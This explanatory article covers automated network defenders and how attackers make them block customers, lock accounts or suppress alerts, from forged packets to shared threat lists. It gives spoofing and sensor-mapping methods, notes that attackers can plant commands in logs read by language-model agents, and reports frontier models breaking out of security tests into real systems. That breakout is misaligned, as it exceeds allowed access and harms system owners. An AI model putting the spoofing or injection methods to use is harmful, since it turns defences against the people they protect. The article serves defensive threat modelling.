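# Automated Network Defenders and How Attackers Can Turn Them Against Their Operators

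## What automated network defenders do and how they can be turned against their owners

An automated network defender is software that detects suspicious activity on a computer network and can act on it without waiting for a person. It might block an internet address, cut a machine off from the network, disable a user's account or change a security setting. Organisations install these systems because there are more alerts than staff can read, and because some attacks finish before anyone opens the first alert. But an attacker who can produce the evidence the software reacts to can make it harm the network it protects. Forged signs of an attack can lead it to block a real customer or disconnect a working server, even if the attacker has no permission to do either.

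### From telemetry to action

All automated defenders run the same loop. The software collects telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request traces that show what is happening on the network, and assesses whether it points to an attack. If so, the software carries out a response action, such as a block, and then resumes collecting telemetry, which now includes the effects of its response.

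*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO research workshop, sorts telemetry into five kinds: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load, operating system traces, and high-level inputs such as the goals of the current mission. Outsiders choose the content of much of the traffic and many of the log entries. Anyone who sends a packet chooses what is in it, and a stranger who fails to log in leaves a username of their choice in the log. Telemetry whose content an outsider can choose is attacker-writable evidence, and a defender's safety depends heavily on how much it relies on such evidence.

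The common response actions are easy to picture, and so are their victims.

- **Blocking an address.** A burst of failed logins comes from one address, and the defender tells the firewall to refuse all traffic from it. If a mobile carrier routes thousands of subscribers through that address, they all lose the service along with the one culprit.
- **Isolating a machine.** A computer starts an unfamiliar program and the defender disconnects it before anything can spread. If the computer prints the labels in a hospital pharmacy and the program was an update, the pharmacy stops.
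- **Disabling an account.** Someone appears to log in from two countries within an hour. A travelling employee loses a day's work, or, if the account belongs to the nightly backup job, nobody notices until they need the backup.
- **Changing a setting.** The defender closes a network port that an intruder could use. The accounts department, whose payment software uses the same port, cannot pay anyone.
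- **Restoring a machine.** The defender returns a server to its last known good state. The malware goes, and so do the morning's orders and the traces that an investigator would have wanted.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

The oldest defenders follow fixed rules that specify what action to take when traffic matches a pattern. Syngress' *Active Response* (2004), a handbook chapter on the open-source intrusion detector Snort, distinguishes two forms. Active response covers any function that alters or blocks traffic in response to a detection, for instance by adding the sender's address to a firewall's block list. Intrusion prevention is the more potent form, in which a device sits in the path of the traffic and drops or rewrites individual packets before they arrive. The difference matters for very short attacks such as the Slammer worm of 2003, which fitted into a single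 404-byte packet. A system that blocked the sender after seeing that packet was too late to stop it.

An advantage of rules is that operators can read them. But rules still produce false positives, because legitimate traffic can contain the same patterns as an attack. Syngress warned that false positives were common even on finely tuned systems.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns which action to take in each situation by trial and reward rather than from such a list. This takes thousands or even millions of practice rounds, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024). Nobody can reset a real network that many times, so the agent practices in a simulator. In the version of the CybORG simulator that Oesch and colleagues examined, the agent sees whether the attacker scanned or exploited each machine in the previous turn and how far the attacker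 has compromised it. Simulators of this sort let the agent add firewall rules, isolate machines or restore them, and then score the result with a numerical reward.

By default, the simulated defender observes every move the attacker makes, which no real defender can. Oesch and colleagues changed the simulator so that it revealed only some moves (half of all newly added users, 15% of new processes, 5% of new sessions). The agent's performance depended on these probabilities, and they warned that an agent trained on unrealistic ones may fail in a real environment. Researchers call this general problem the sim-to-real gap. It also affects the operator's own users. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that without simulated ordinary users, an agent may learn to defend successfully while significantly disrupting normal traffic. Such an agent isn't penalized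 during training for cutting users off.

When such an agent does something strange, the operator will struggle to find out why. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, note that the learned policy is stored in neural-network weights that people find hard to interpret. They add that many of these agents accept only a fixed number of inputs and actions, so operators must retrain them for a computer network of a different size.

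Language-model agents, which are large language models that read data, call tools and carry out steps towards a goal, avoid some of that rigidity. Given an alert, an agent can look up related log entries, compare them with published threat reports, write a summary and request a response action. In the CAGE-2 contest, where programs defend a simulated company network, a defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning entry without retraining, according to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). But these agents have a new weakness. The model reads its instructions and the log text as one stream, so it can treat words that an attacker plants in a log as a command.

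Some designs combine the approaches. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), algorithms decide in under a tenth of a second, and a language model writes the explanation in a median of 3.78 seconds, about 60% of the total response time.

As of late 2026, these kinds of defender are at very different stages. Rule-based response is long established, and Snort users could already connect their detector to commercial firewalls more than twenty years ago. Reinforcement-learning defenders are still largely research systems. In 2024 Oesch and colleagues wrote that practitioners did not use autonomous agents at all, and the newest work does not suggest that this has changed much. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) moved agents from a simulator to a cyber range, a practice network with real hosts. *FOE-Dreamer* (November 2026) still identifies the gap between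 simulator and operational network as the recurring obstacle to deployment, and its own "operational network" is emulated, running real software in a cloud.

Security teams use language models daily, but mostly for reading and writing. Security operations centres are the teams that watch an organisation's network and respond to attacks. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), their staff said they used the models to draft reports, summarise threat intelligence and train new employees. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 responses, found that 79% of centres used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Swimlane, a company that sells security automation, summarised a separate SANS survey on AI in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*. The summary reports 39% adoption for automated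 incident response, and that only 37% of practitioners trust AI. None of these figures shows how often the software acts without human approval, so 39% is probably closer to an upper limit on unattended AI response than to a measure of it.

*SENTINEL-RL* lists five questions that security chiefs consistently ask before they authorise an autonomous agent: how much harm false positives will do, whether staff can reverse an action, how to test a containment plan before running it, how to satisfy auditors, and when a human must step in. These questions are sensible, but they address wrong actions only as accidents and leave out who might be able to cause one on purpose.

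### The confused deputy

That omission matters because the attacker supplies the input, and the defender acts on it with the operator's privileges. Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy.

The name comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

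Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one permission from the user who ran it and another from the system, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Hardy also noticed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody added the extra permission.

A detection rule that only raises alerts can be wrong a dozen times a day, and each false alert takes a few minutes to read. If the operator connects the same rule to the firewall so that it blocks traffic automatically, each of those errors cuts somebody off. An outsider who could already trigger the alert can now trigger the block. For example, an outsider with no permission to change a retailer's firewall may be able to send traffic that appears to be an attack from the retailer's payment provider, so that the automated defender, which does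 have permission, blocks the provider.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output using only a token the user had given it, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token to give. Capabilities help less with a network defender, because its job is to pick out hostile traffic, and so hostile input has to influence which address it blocks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data must not affect trusted operations. A defender that reads outside traffic and acts on it cannot meet that requirement in full, but the operator can still decide which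 actions untrusted data may influence, and how far.

### What the attacker wants

An induced response is a response action that an attacker deliberately causes because it harms the operator. An attacker may want one for several different reasons.

The best-known aim of these attacks is to cut off legitimate users. A 2004 Syngress chapter describes how an attacker sends attack-like packets under faked source addresses, causing the defender to block the real owners of those addresses. The chapter gives this self-imposed denial of service as a primary reason many corporations hesitated to adopt active response. The method appeals to attackers because triggering a block may take far less traffic than flooding a large website. The concern has returned with AI-driven tools. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper SANS published in May 2026, describes how attackers can manipulate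 automated response to disrupt a business and calls for safeguards that take account of the privileges involved.

An attacker may instead want the defender to weaken a setting and leave it that way. For example, the defender might loosen a rule that seems to cause false alarms, or reroute traffic around an inspection point. Dotterrer and colleagues write that an incorrect defensive action may disrupt friendly systems or create gaps for adversaries to exploit. A gap is likely to last longer than a disruption, since users complain about outages but not about missing restrictions.

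An attacker already inside the network can also use the defender to hide the intrusion. The defender might close the relevant alert, add a compromised machine to a list of exceptions, or erase evidence by restoring a machine. If the defender is a language-model agent, the attacker might also plant text that influences the summary a human analyst reads later.

Attackers can also use automated responses to take up the staff's attention. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes security operations centres that already process high volumes of alerts, many of them under added pressure from false positives. An attacker who sets off a hundred minor responses gives the staff a hundred things to check and perhaps undo, which delays their work on the real intrusion even if each response does little harm. If the staff tire of this and raise the alarm threshold, the attacker has also weakened a setting.

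In ordinary evasion, an attacker disguises malicious activity so that the defender fails to react, which leaves the network about as protected as it would be with no defender. In an induced response, the defender does react and uses its own authority to do the damage, so the loss can exceed anything the attacker could have done directly. Hiding an intrusion is a borderline case. It is an induced response if the defender took an action, such as closing an alert or wiping a disk, and evasion if the defender did nothing.

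Making a defender more sensitive makes it harder for attackers to evade but, other things being equal, easier for them to trigger on purpose. A high detection rate is therefore not evidence that a product is safe to connect to a firewall.

### Why operators hand over authority anyway

An operator could avoid induced responses by leaving every action to a person, but people may respond too slowly. This concern predates language models. In 2003, the Slammer worm spread too fast for people to contain it. At the NATO workshop in 2017, Kott and colleagues reported a growing recognition that defence would need agents that react far faster than humans, before malware did major damage or destroyed the agents themselves.

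AI has strengthened the argument for automated defense. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude to run an intrusion campaign with limited human involvement. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack and say it compromised multiple networks at once with open-source tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, says AI has cut some attack work from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. If an analyst takes twenty minutes to approve isolating a machine, the attackers may already have taken the data.

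The evidence that attacks are fast is stronger than the evidence that they have multiplied. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NCSC had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks "across the complete intrusion lifecycle" in real systems. This seems to conflict with the West Point description of the 2025 campaign, though the two may differ mainly over how much human help still counts as autonomous. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. There is still little doubt that AI's offensive capability is growing. Martin also reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had a model break out of a security test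 into somebody's real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations that frontier models had changed their risk.

### Cyber Shield

The British government has built a national programme on the speed argument. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC set out its plan for Cyber Shield, which it is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. "Red" AI agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) gives the six functions that the NCSC considers necessary:

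- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems
- federated agents, which can work for a single organisation or join in national operations
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- sharing of insights between organisations, so that agents can detect and contain threats they learn about from one another
- scanning of critical British address ranges
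- rapid mitigation at national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains

Automated scanning is already running in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities is not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Britain's July plan was to "test, iterate, scale", starting with government and critical sectors, with no timeline given. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had earlier spoken of a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

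People in the industry welcomed the scheme's ambition but doubted that it could be delivered. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that legacy infrastructure and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending at machine speed, and that agents working on poor data could amplify existing weaknesses. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, objected that attackers today mostly breach organisations through weak passwords and misconfigurations, which the scheme is not designed to counter. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed that these basics matter but thought defenders could not wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting.

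The NCSC is building an agentic defence system, but its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. He made the case in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin reports his argument, an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no clear success state. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a patch that takes down remote access or a firewall rule that breaks a business function can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. His point about feedback fits the research on reinforcement learning, where everything the agent learns depends on a reward that somebody has to define.

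Chismon's examples are accidental mistakes, and the industry critics worried mainly about old systems, cost and neglected basics. An attacker who deliberately provoked Cyber Shield would pose a different problem, and the plan's strengths would make it worse. If agents share what they detect and a national service blocks what they report, false evidence planted at one organisation could cut off legitimate services at many. The NCSC requires agents to cooperate through secure channels, which stops an outsider from impersonating an agent but not from feeding false evidence to a genuine agent that then passes it on.

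## Listing the actions and finding out who can trigger them

Whether strangers can turn a defender against its operator's customers depends on which response actions it is allowed to take and who can supply the data that triggers them. The usual way to find out is to make a table with one row for each response action, listing its trigger, the evidence behind the trigger, who can write that evidence, and who would be harmed if an attacker induced the action.

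The list of actions should come from the defender's permissions, because its current rules may use only some of them. If its firewall login lets it block any address, "block any address" goes in the table, even if the current rules do so only twice a year. Syngress sorts network responses by layer, which helps to avoid missing any. The defender can switch off a port on a network switch, block an address at the firewall, send a forged message that ends a single connection, or rewrite a packet's contents in transit. The list should also include actions on accounts, machines and alerts.

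The operator then traces each trigger back to raw data. "Five failed logins in a minute" is a count of log entries, and each entry contains a username and an address that someone outside supplied. When a rule requires two conditions, the attacker has to fake both, so the difficulty depends on the harder one, but the attacker will pick the easier one if either is enough.

Here is a first attempt for Marlow Parts, an invented wholesaler of bicycle parts with a web shop, a warehouse and 200 staff.

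| Response action | Trigger | Evidence | Who can write it | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for 24 hours | Probes of 50 closed ports within a minute | Sender address on single packets | Anyone who can send forged packets | The address's real owner, such as the payment provider |
| Block an address for 24 hours | A known attack string in a web request | Request text and sender address, over a completed connection | Anyone, but only from an address where they receive replies | Everyone else behind that address, such as a dealer's whole office |
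| Lock an account for 30 minutes | Five failed logins | The username typed | Anyone who knows or guesses the username | The employee with that username |
| Isolate a computer | A file that matches a malware signature | The file's contents | Anyone who can get a file onto the computer, for instance by email | The warehouse, if the computer runs its order terminal |
| Block a website for all staff | An entry in a shared threat list | Another organisation's report | Anyone who can mislead that organisation | Staff who order from the supplier that owns the site |

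The first two rows have the same action but very different risks. To block someone sensibly, a defender needs evidence that an attack took place and evidence of who carried it out. In the first row, the port probes are real, but the sender's address is false, and the firewall uses that address to decide whom to block. The firewall can therefore block the wrong party every time, even if the detector is right about every attack.

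### How a packet carries a false sender

Every packet on the internet carries its sender's address and its recipient's, and the sending computer fills in both. Routers need the recipient's address to deliver the packet, but many never check the sender's. An attacker can write the payment provider's address in the sender field and send Marlow's firewall a packet that appears to come from the provider.

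Any reply goes to the payment provider, so the attacker never sees it. The attacker doesn't need the reply with a connectionless protocol such as UDP, because one packet can be a complete message. If that packet looks like an attack, it is enough for the detector to raise an alarm and block the supposed sender.

TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, requires a three-step handshake before any data flows:

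1. The client sends an opening packet, known as a SYN.
2. The server replies to the claimed address with a 32-bit number of its own.
3. The client sends back a packet that acknowledges that number.

An attacker who has forged the address never receives the server's sequence number and must guess it from about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the server picks its numbers unpredictably and the attacker cannot read the traffic between the server and that address, a completed handshake is good evidence that the client can receive packets there. The opening SYN alone is as easy to forge as a UDP packet, and a port probe often consists only of a SYN.

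Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described how an attacker could exploit intrusion detectors that react automatically. By forging traffic from a network's DNS servers, which translate names into addresses, the attacker could make the detector cut the network off from all of them. A detector that only ends suspicious connections can interrupt a few legitimate ones, while one that rewrites router filters can cut off whole sites.

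They also warned that a detector might record data without first seeing a handshake, which would let an attacker fake TCP attacks as easily as UDP ones. They tested four of the most popular detectors and found serious, exploitable errors in how each one reconstructed traffic. Those products are long gone, but an operator still has to check that the detector, and not just the server behind it, requires a completed handshake.

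### The argument over shunning

By 2000, practitioners were arguing about whether to use automatic blocking at all. In *Automated IDS response*, a thread he started on the Firewall Wizards mailing list, Michael Rash (2000) proposed that a detector should block an address only for attacks that require two-way communication, such as an exploit sent to a web server.

Some products already worked roughly as Rash suggested. Warfield recommended PortSentry, a tool that blocked port scanners, for scans that completed a TCP connection. He advised against using it for UDP or "stealth" TCP scans, which never complete the handshake, so attackers can forge them.

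Graham, chief technology officer of the security company Network ICE, described a different safeguard. The company's product took no action when somebody probed a computer for Back Orifice, a program that gave intruders remote control of Windows machines. Such probes could be forged, and the average cable-modem customer received 20 genuine scans a day anyway. The product started blocking if the computer answered the probe, which was much better evidence because the answer came from the operator's own machine. But Back Orifice used UDP by default, so the answer showed that the computer was infected but not who had sent the probe. That made it a good reason to isolate the computer but a weaker reason to block the address.

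Others on the list wanted no automatic blocking. Spitzner preferred automated alerts and admitted he had once cut himself off with a misconfigured firewall. He also thought most scans needed no response, because they only gathered information and the firewall was already stopping them. Crumrine, writing from the US State Department, was uneasy about "AI being introduced at this level" and, for the time being, trusted a human more than a machine.

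The trade press gave the same advice about "shunning", which means refusing all traffic from an address for a set time. Network Computing's *A Rookie's Guide to Defensive Blocks*, from the early 2000s, described a detector that shuns on a certain UDP packet. An attacker could forge that packet from every address at AOL, then one of the largest internet providers, and so block all AOL users from the company. Its companion article, *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, told readers not to shun on UDP, on ICMP (the protocol behind "ping") or on TCP packets outside an existing connection, because doing so was "asking for a denial of service".

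That rule is still sound. Applying it at Marlow would remove the first row of the table and lose little, since the probes hit closed ports and achieved nothing.

The second row still applies, because a completed handshake shows where the attacker can receive replies but doesn't identify the attacker. The *Rookie's Guide* pointed out that an attacker behind a shared address can get an entire organisation shut out, and that dial-up providers kept reassigning addresses, so a block could outlast the attacker's use of the address. An attacker who wants to cut off one of Marlow's dealers can visit the dealer's shop, join the guest wifi and attack from there. This takes more effort than forging packets and reaches far fewer victims. Web services behind a proxy often read the client's address from a line of text in the request. Unless the proxy overwrites that line, any client can put a false address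 there, even after completing a handshake.

### Names in place of addresses

Account lockout has the same weakness. Anyone can type another person's username, just as anyone can write another computer's address on a packet. A failed login shows only that someone entered the wrong password. It could have been the owner making a mistake or a stranger guessing, but the system locks the owner out either way.

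MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, has a separate entry for this one, *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*. It describes a lockout that outsiders can trigger too easily and so use to keep legitimate users out. MITRE's best-known example, reproduced by the security site Glexia, is the auction site eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user ID and locked an account for a while after three wrong passwords. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that ID and then bid without competition. MITRE calls this a famous case of exploitation but describes only what a bidder could do, and gives no date or victim.

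This weakness still appears in new products. GCVE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism* lists 17 such vulnerabilities. One, from July 2025, lets a remote attacker with no account lock legitimate users out of Mitsubishi Electric's MELSEC iQ-F industrial controllers by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. cve.yack.one's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism* lists the same flaw in Dell's PowerScale InsightIQ, dated October 2026, with a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10.

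That score may understate the problem for a company under attack. Usernames are rarely secret, and at many companies they are the first half of an email address. An intruder who locked the administrators' accounts at the right moment would delay the response to the attack. Triggers that rely on successful logins, such as a rule against logging in from two countries within an hour, are harder to fake because the attacker needs a working password.

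### Strangers steering real blocking systems

The most thorough measurements of forged triggers come from national censorship systems, which are much larger than a company firewall. These systems inspect traffic that crosses a border and cut connections that contain forbidden words or site names. Some then keep blocking traffic between the same two computers for a minute or more, even if the new traffic contains nothing forbidden. Researchers call this residual censorship, and it works much like shunning.

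In *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether a third party could trigger such a block between two computers that had done nothing forbidden. They controlled two servers in Beijing, one in Tehran and one in Qaraghandy, Kazakhstan, along with 17 "victim" computers around the world. They sent the attacks from Seattle, through a University of Washington service that sends packets with false sender addresses only to recipients who have agreed to receive them. In each trial, the service sent forbidden content to one of the servers under a victim's address. The victim then made an innocent request to the same server, and the team recorded whether the request got through. They ran each attack 20 times.

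In Iran, every attack succeeded against every victim. In Kazakhstan, attacks that put the forbidden content in an encrypted web request always succeeded, but those that used plain web requests failed against half of the victims. Success rates in China ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the victim, the server and the protocol. The team suspected that the attacker's packets and the victim's sometimes passed through different censorship machines, so a block on one did not affect the other. The records of network routes mostly fitted this explanation, but they did not show why encrypted requests succeeded so much more often in Kazakhstan.

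These censors do track connections, which should have prevented the attack. But none of them required a complete handshake, and the censor at one Indian internet provider required no handshake at all. Bock and colleagues think national censors would struggle to fix this, because traffic often enters a country by one route and leaves by another, so only half of a handshake may pass through any single machine. A company with one internet gateway doesn't have this difficulty, because both halves pass through the gateway.

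The attack is cheap. Iran and Kazakhstan block only the exact combination of two addresses and two port numbers, the labels that computers use to keep connections apart. Since an attacker cannot know which port the victim will use next, blocking the victim from one service means triggering the censor for all 65,535 possible source ports before the first block expires. Each trigger takes two packets, and a block in Kazakhstan lasts 120 seconds:

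2 × 65,535 / 120 ≈ 1,093 packets per second

That comes to about 630 kilobits per second, less than many video calls use. Iran's blocks last 180 seconds, so 728 packets per second are enough. The team calculated these rates but did not run the attack at that scale. In their trials, they gave the attacker the victim's port.

Their figure for China is far lower, four packets every three minutes, because some of China's blocks cover all of the victim's ports at once. It appears to apply only to an attacker inside China, where the team launched no attacks.

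In Iran and Kazakhstan, the victims' own computers also prolonged the blocks. The censors restarted the timer whenever they saw another matching packet, and computers automatically resend packets that get no reply. Bock and colleagues advise victims to stop trying to reconnect and wait a few minutes. An operator who sets timed blocks should check whether retries restart the timer, because if they do, a ten-minute block can last all day.

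The attack has limits. The attacker needs a network that lets out packets with false source addresses, and the team's own machines inside the three countries were all on networks that filtered such packets. The attacker must also generally be on the same side of the censor as the victim, must share enough of the victim's route, and cannot directly see whether the block worked.

Four years later, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues found the same weakness in China's newer blocking of QUIC, a web protocol that runs over UDP (*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, 2025). In their tests, forged packets heavily disrupted traffic from 17 of 32 cloud locations. They reported the problem to China's computer emergency team and received no response. According to their conference slides, China stopped applying the block to incoming traffic in March 2025, but the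 attack still worked from inside the country.

People can also steer a censor without forgery. Bock and colleagues recount that in 2014 the developers of VPN Gate, an anti-censorship service, noticed that China's firewall was copying their published server list and blocking every address on it without checking. They mixed innocent addresses into the list, and for two days, until the censors added a verification step, they could choose what the firewall blocked. The defender in Marlow's last row has the same flaw, since it blocks whatever appears on somebody else's list.

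Censors differ from company defenders in scale and purpose, so these success rates don't carry over to a commercial product. But commercial equipment has the same underlying fault. In a companion study, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that ordinary firewalls and intrusion prevention systems in countries without censorship are open to the same techniques. The attacker in that study used the devices to flood a victim with traffic rather than to block anyone.

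### Incidents outside the laboratory

The clearest recent case involves Tor, an anonymity network that routes traffic through volunteer-run relays. From 20 October 2024, someone sent SYN packets across the internet with Tor relays' addresses in the sender field, so that the relays seemed to be scanning for open ports. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, explains that this set off automated abuse complaints to the data centres hosting the relays. A few relays went offline temporarily, and some hosting companies suspended customers or blocked Tor addresses. Investigators traced the forged packets and had the source shut down on 7 November.

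Many of the complaints came from a single company. The relay operator Pierre Bourdon wrote to a mailing list for network engineers that the company complained to the owner of any address from which a SYN packet reached port 22, the port for remote logins. The company told Bourdon that it had logged 1.3 billion attacks in a day. Corallo (2024), in *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, replied that many networks send automatic complaints on similarly thin evidence, and that hosting companies receive too many to investigate. *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024), a thread on the relay operators' mailing list, reports that one operator blocked all traffic to the supposedly attacked network on 30 October and still received a new complaint about attacks on it days later.

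The Tor Project said the incident had no effect on users, while OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Attacked the Darknet During U.S. Election* (2024) reported that some of them temporarily lost access. Without breaking into a relay or a hosting company, the attacker used forged packets to make one firm's software report the relays for abuse. Some hosting companies then suspended their customers, and it isn't clear how many of those suspensions a person reviewed first.

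VPN Gate and Tor are real cases, but in neither did an attacker cause an outage at an ordinary company by provoking its own firewall. Public accounts of such attacks are harder to find, which is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the victim might never recognise one. Marlow's firewall log would show a port scan from the payment provider followed by a correct block, and the staff would probably record a false positive and add an exception.

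### Checking the table for gaps

A table like Marlow's can easily miss whole kinds of attack, because the people who fill it in tend to start from the alerts they already know. They can check it for gaps using *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), which sorts attackers' targets into four categories: intent, evidence, delegation and human comprehension. Dykstra argues that attackers exploit what an organisation doesn't understand about its own automated systems. One of his running examples is a cyber-defence agent that an attacker induces to block a legitimate service, revoke the wrong credentials or suppress an important alert.

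**Evidence** is the category Marlow's table covers best, since two of its columns deal only with evidence. Dykstra also warns about evidence that the defender produces itself. If an agent closes an alert and also writes the explanation for closing it, the explanation is poor support for the decision.

**Delegation** gives the defender some of the operator's authority, and an attacker can use it much as Hardy's user used the compiler's. This is why the list includes every action the permissions allow. If Marlow's defender can also disable administrator accounts, that action needs a row even if no current rule uses it.

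Considering **intent** turns up a missing row. Operators give newer defenders goals in ordinary language, and the software has to turn them into specific behaviour. Dykstra gives the example of an instruction to "reduce alert volume", which might lead an agent to suppress noisy signals that matter. Suppose Marlow's defender has such an instruction and now closes any type of alert that staff have dismissed 20 times. An attacker could set off a harmless version of the alert 20 times, let staff dismiss each one, and then carry out the real attack. Closing an alert doesn't feel like an action, so it is easy to leave out, but it needs a sixth row, with past dismissals as its evidence. Anyone who can set off the alert can write that evidence, and the company itself gets hurt.

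**Human comprehension** covers the people who are supposed to catch mistakes. If an analyst at Marlow must approve the isolation of a server, the summary the analyst reads is evidence too, and somebody should trace where its contents come from. The summary may contain text from a web request, including text planted to steer a language model.

Dykstra based his categories on reasoning and worked examples, not experiments, and he says that they overlap. For example, a forged port scan that gets the payment provider blocked is an attack on both evidence and delegation. The overlap does no harm in a checklist, where finding the same gap twice takes only a few extra minutes, though it would be a nuisance in a classification.

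He also points out that if the system doesn't preserve its reasoning, responders may later see that a policy changed but not why. For address blocks, the most useful detail to log is whether the sender had completed a handshake. With that in the log, Marlow's staff could see at once that the scan that appeared to come from their payment provider might have come from anyone.

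## What an attacker can learn by probing the responses

Marlow's staff filled in their table from the defender's rules and permissions, which outsiders cannot read. An outsider can still work out much of the table by response mapping, which means sending Marlow suspicious inputs and watching which actions each one produces.

Attackers can easily see many of a defender's reactions. If a firewall refuses a connection, the person connecting gets an error at once; if it ignores the connection, the attempt times out. A login page that says "account locked" reveals the action, and a stranger who keeps checking also learns how long the lock lasts. Sometimes the change is small, such as a page loading more slowly or asking visitors to solve a puzzle. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, point out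 that attackers can study a learned intrusion detector through its response times and resource use even if they never see its decisions. Some defenders also publish reports of what they have detected, and researchers have measured in detail what those reports reveal.

### Finding hidden sensors through public reports

The Internet Storm Center, run by the SANS Institute, collects firewall logs from volunteers and publishes daily statistics that help people spot new worms and blacklist hostile addresses. It keeps the volunteers' addresses secret so that attackers cannot avoid these sensors or feed them false data. *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) showed that the published statistics were enough to reveal the secret addresses.

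The simplest method is to send a packet to one address, wait for the next report and see if the packet appears in it. Volunteers sent in their logs about once an hour, so each check took about two hours, and there were 2.1 billion addresses to check. Bethencourt and colleagues made this practical by testing many addresses at once. The center's reports listed, for each port number, how many different sensors had received packets on that port. An attacker can therefore use the port number as a label:

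1. Divide the addresses into blocks and give each block its own port number.
2. Send a packet to every address, using its block's port.
3. Wait two hours and read the report, which now gives the number of sensors in each block.
4. Discard the blocks with no sensors, divide the others into smaller blocks, and repeat until every remaining block consists entirely of sensors.

The attacker can skip one piece of each divided block. If a block holds 12 sensors and the first three of its four pieces turn out to hold 5, 0 and 4, the last piece must hold 3.

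Packets from other sources also appear in the reports and distort the counts. To correct for this, the attacker can choose quiet ports, of which there were plenty, and send each address several packets instead of one. For example, on a port that normally gets fewer than five reports a day, the attacker sends five packets to each address, divides the reported count by five and rounds down.

Bethencourt and colleagues simulated the attack on the center's real set of 687,340 monitored addresses. In each of these runs the attacker found all of them, with no false positives.

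| Upload speed | Cable modems needed in 2005 | Data sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.544 Mbit/s | About 12 | 440 GB | 33 days 17 hours |
| 38.4 Mbit/s | About 250 | 687 GB | 4 days 16 hours |
| 384 Mbit/s | About 2,500 | 1,300 GB | 2 days 22 hours |

The last tenfold increase in speed saves less than two days, because the attacker is already spending most of the time waiting for reports. A slow attacker can save time by finding fewer of the sensors. At the lowest speed, an attacker willing to miss 26% of them finishes in under 16 days.

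The center's sensors were widely scattered, which made them hard to map. Symantec's rival network, DeepSight, showed its members much more about each event, including the time, the sender's address and both port numbers. Bethencourt and colleagues calculated that an attacker could write each probe's target address into those fields and map the whole network in one pass.

They worried mostly about worms that would avoid the sensors. But a map also helps an attacker who wants to get an innocent address blacklisted. Forged packets count only if they reach a sensor. With the map, an attacker can send them to 687,340 addresses instead of 2.1 billion, about 3,000 times fewer. The map stays useful for a long time because organisations cannot easily change their addresses.

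### Trying it on live networks

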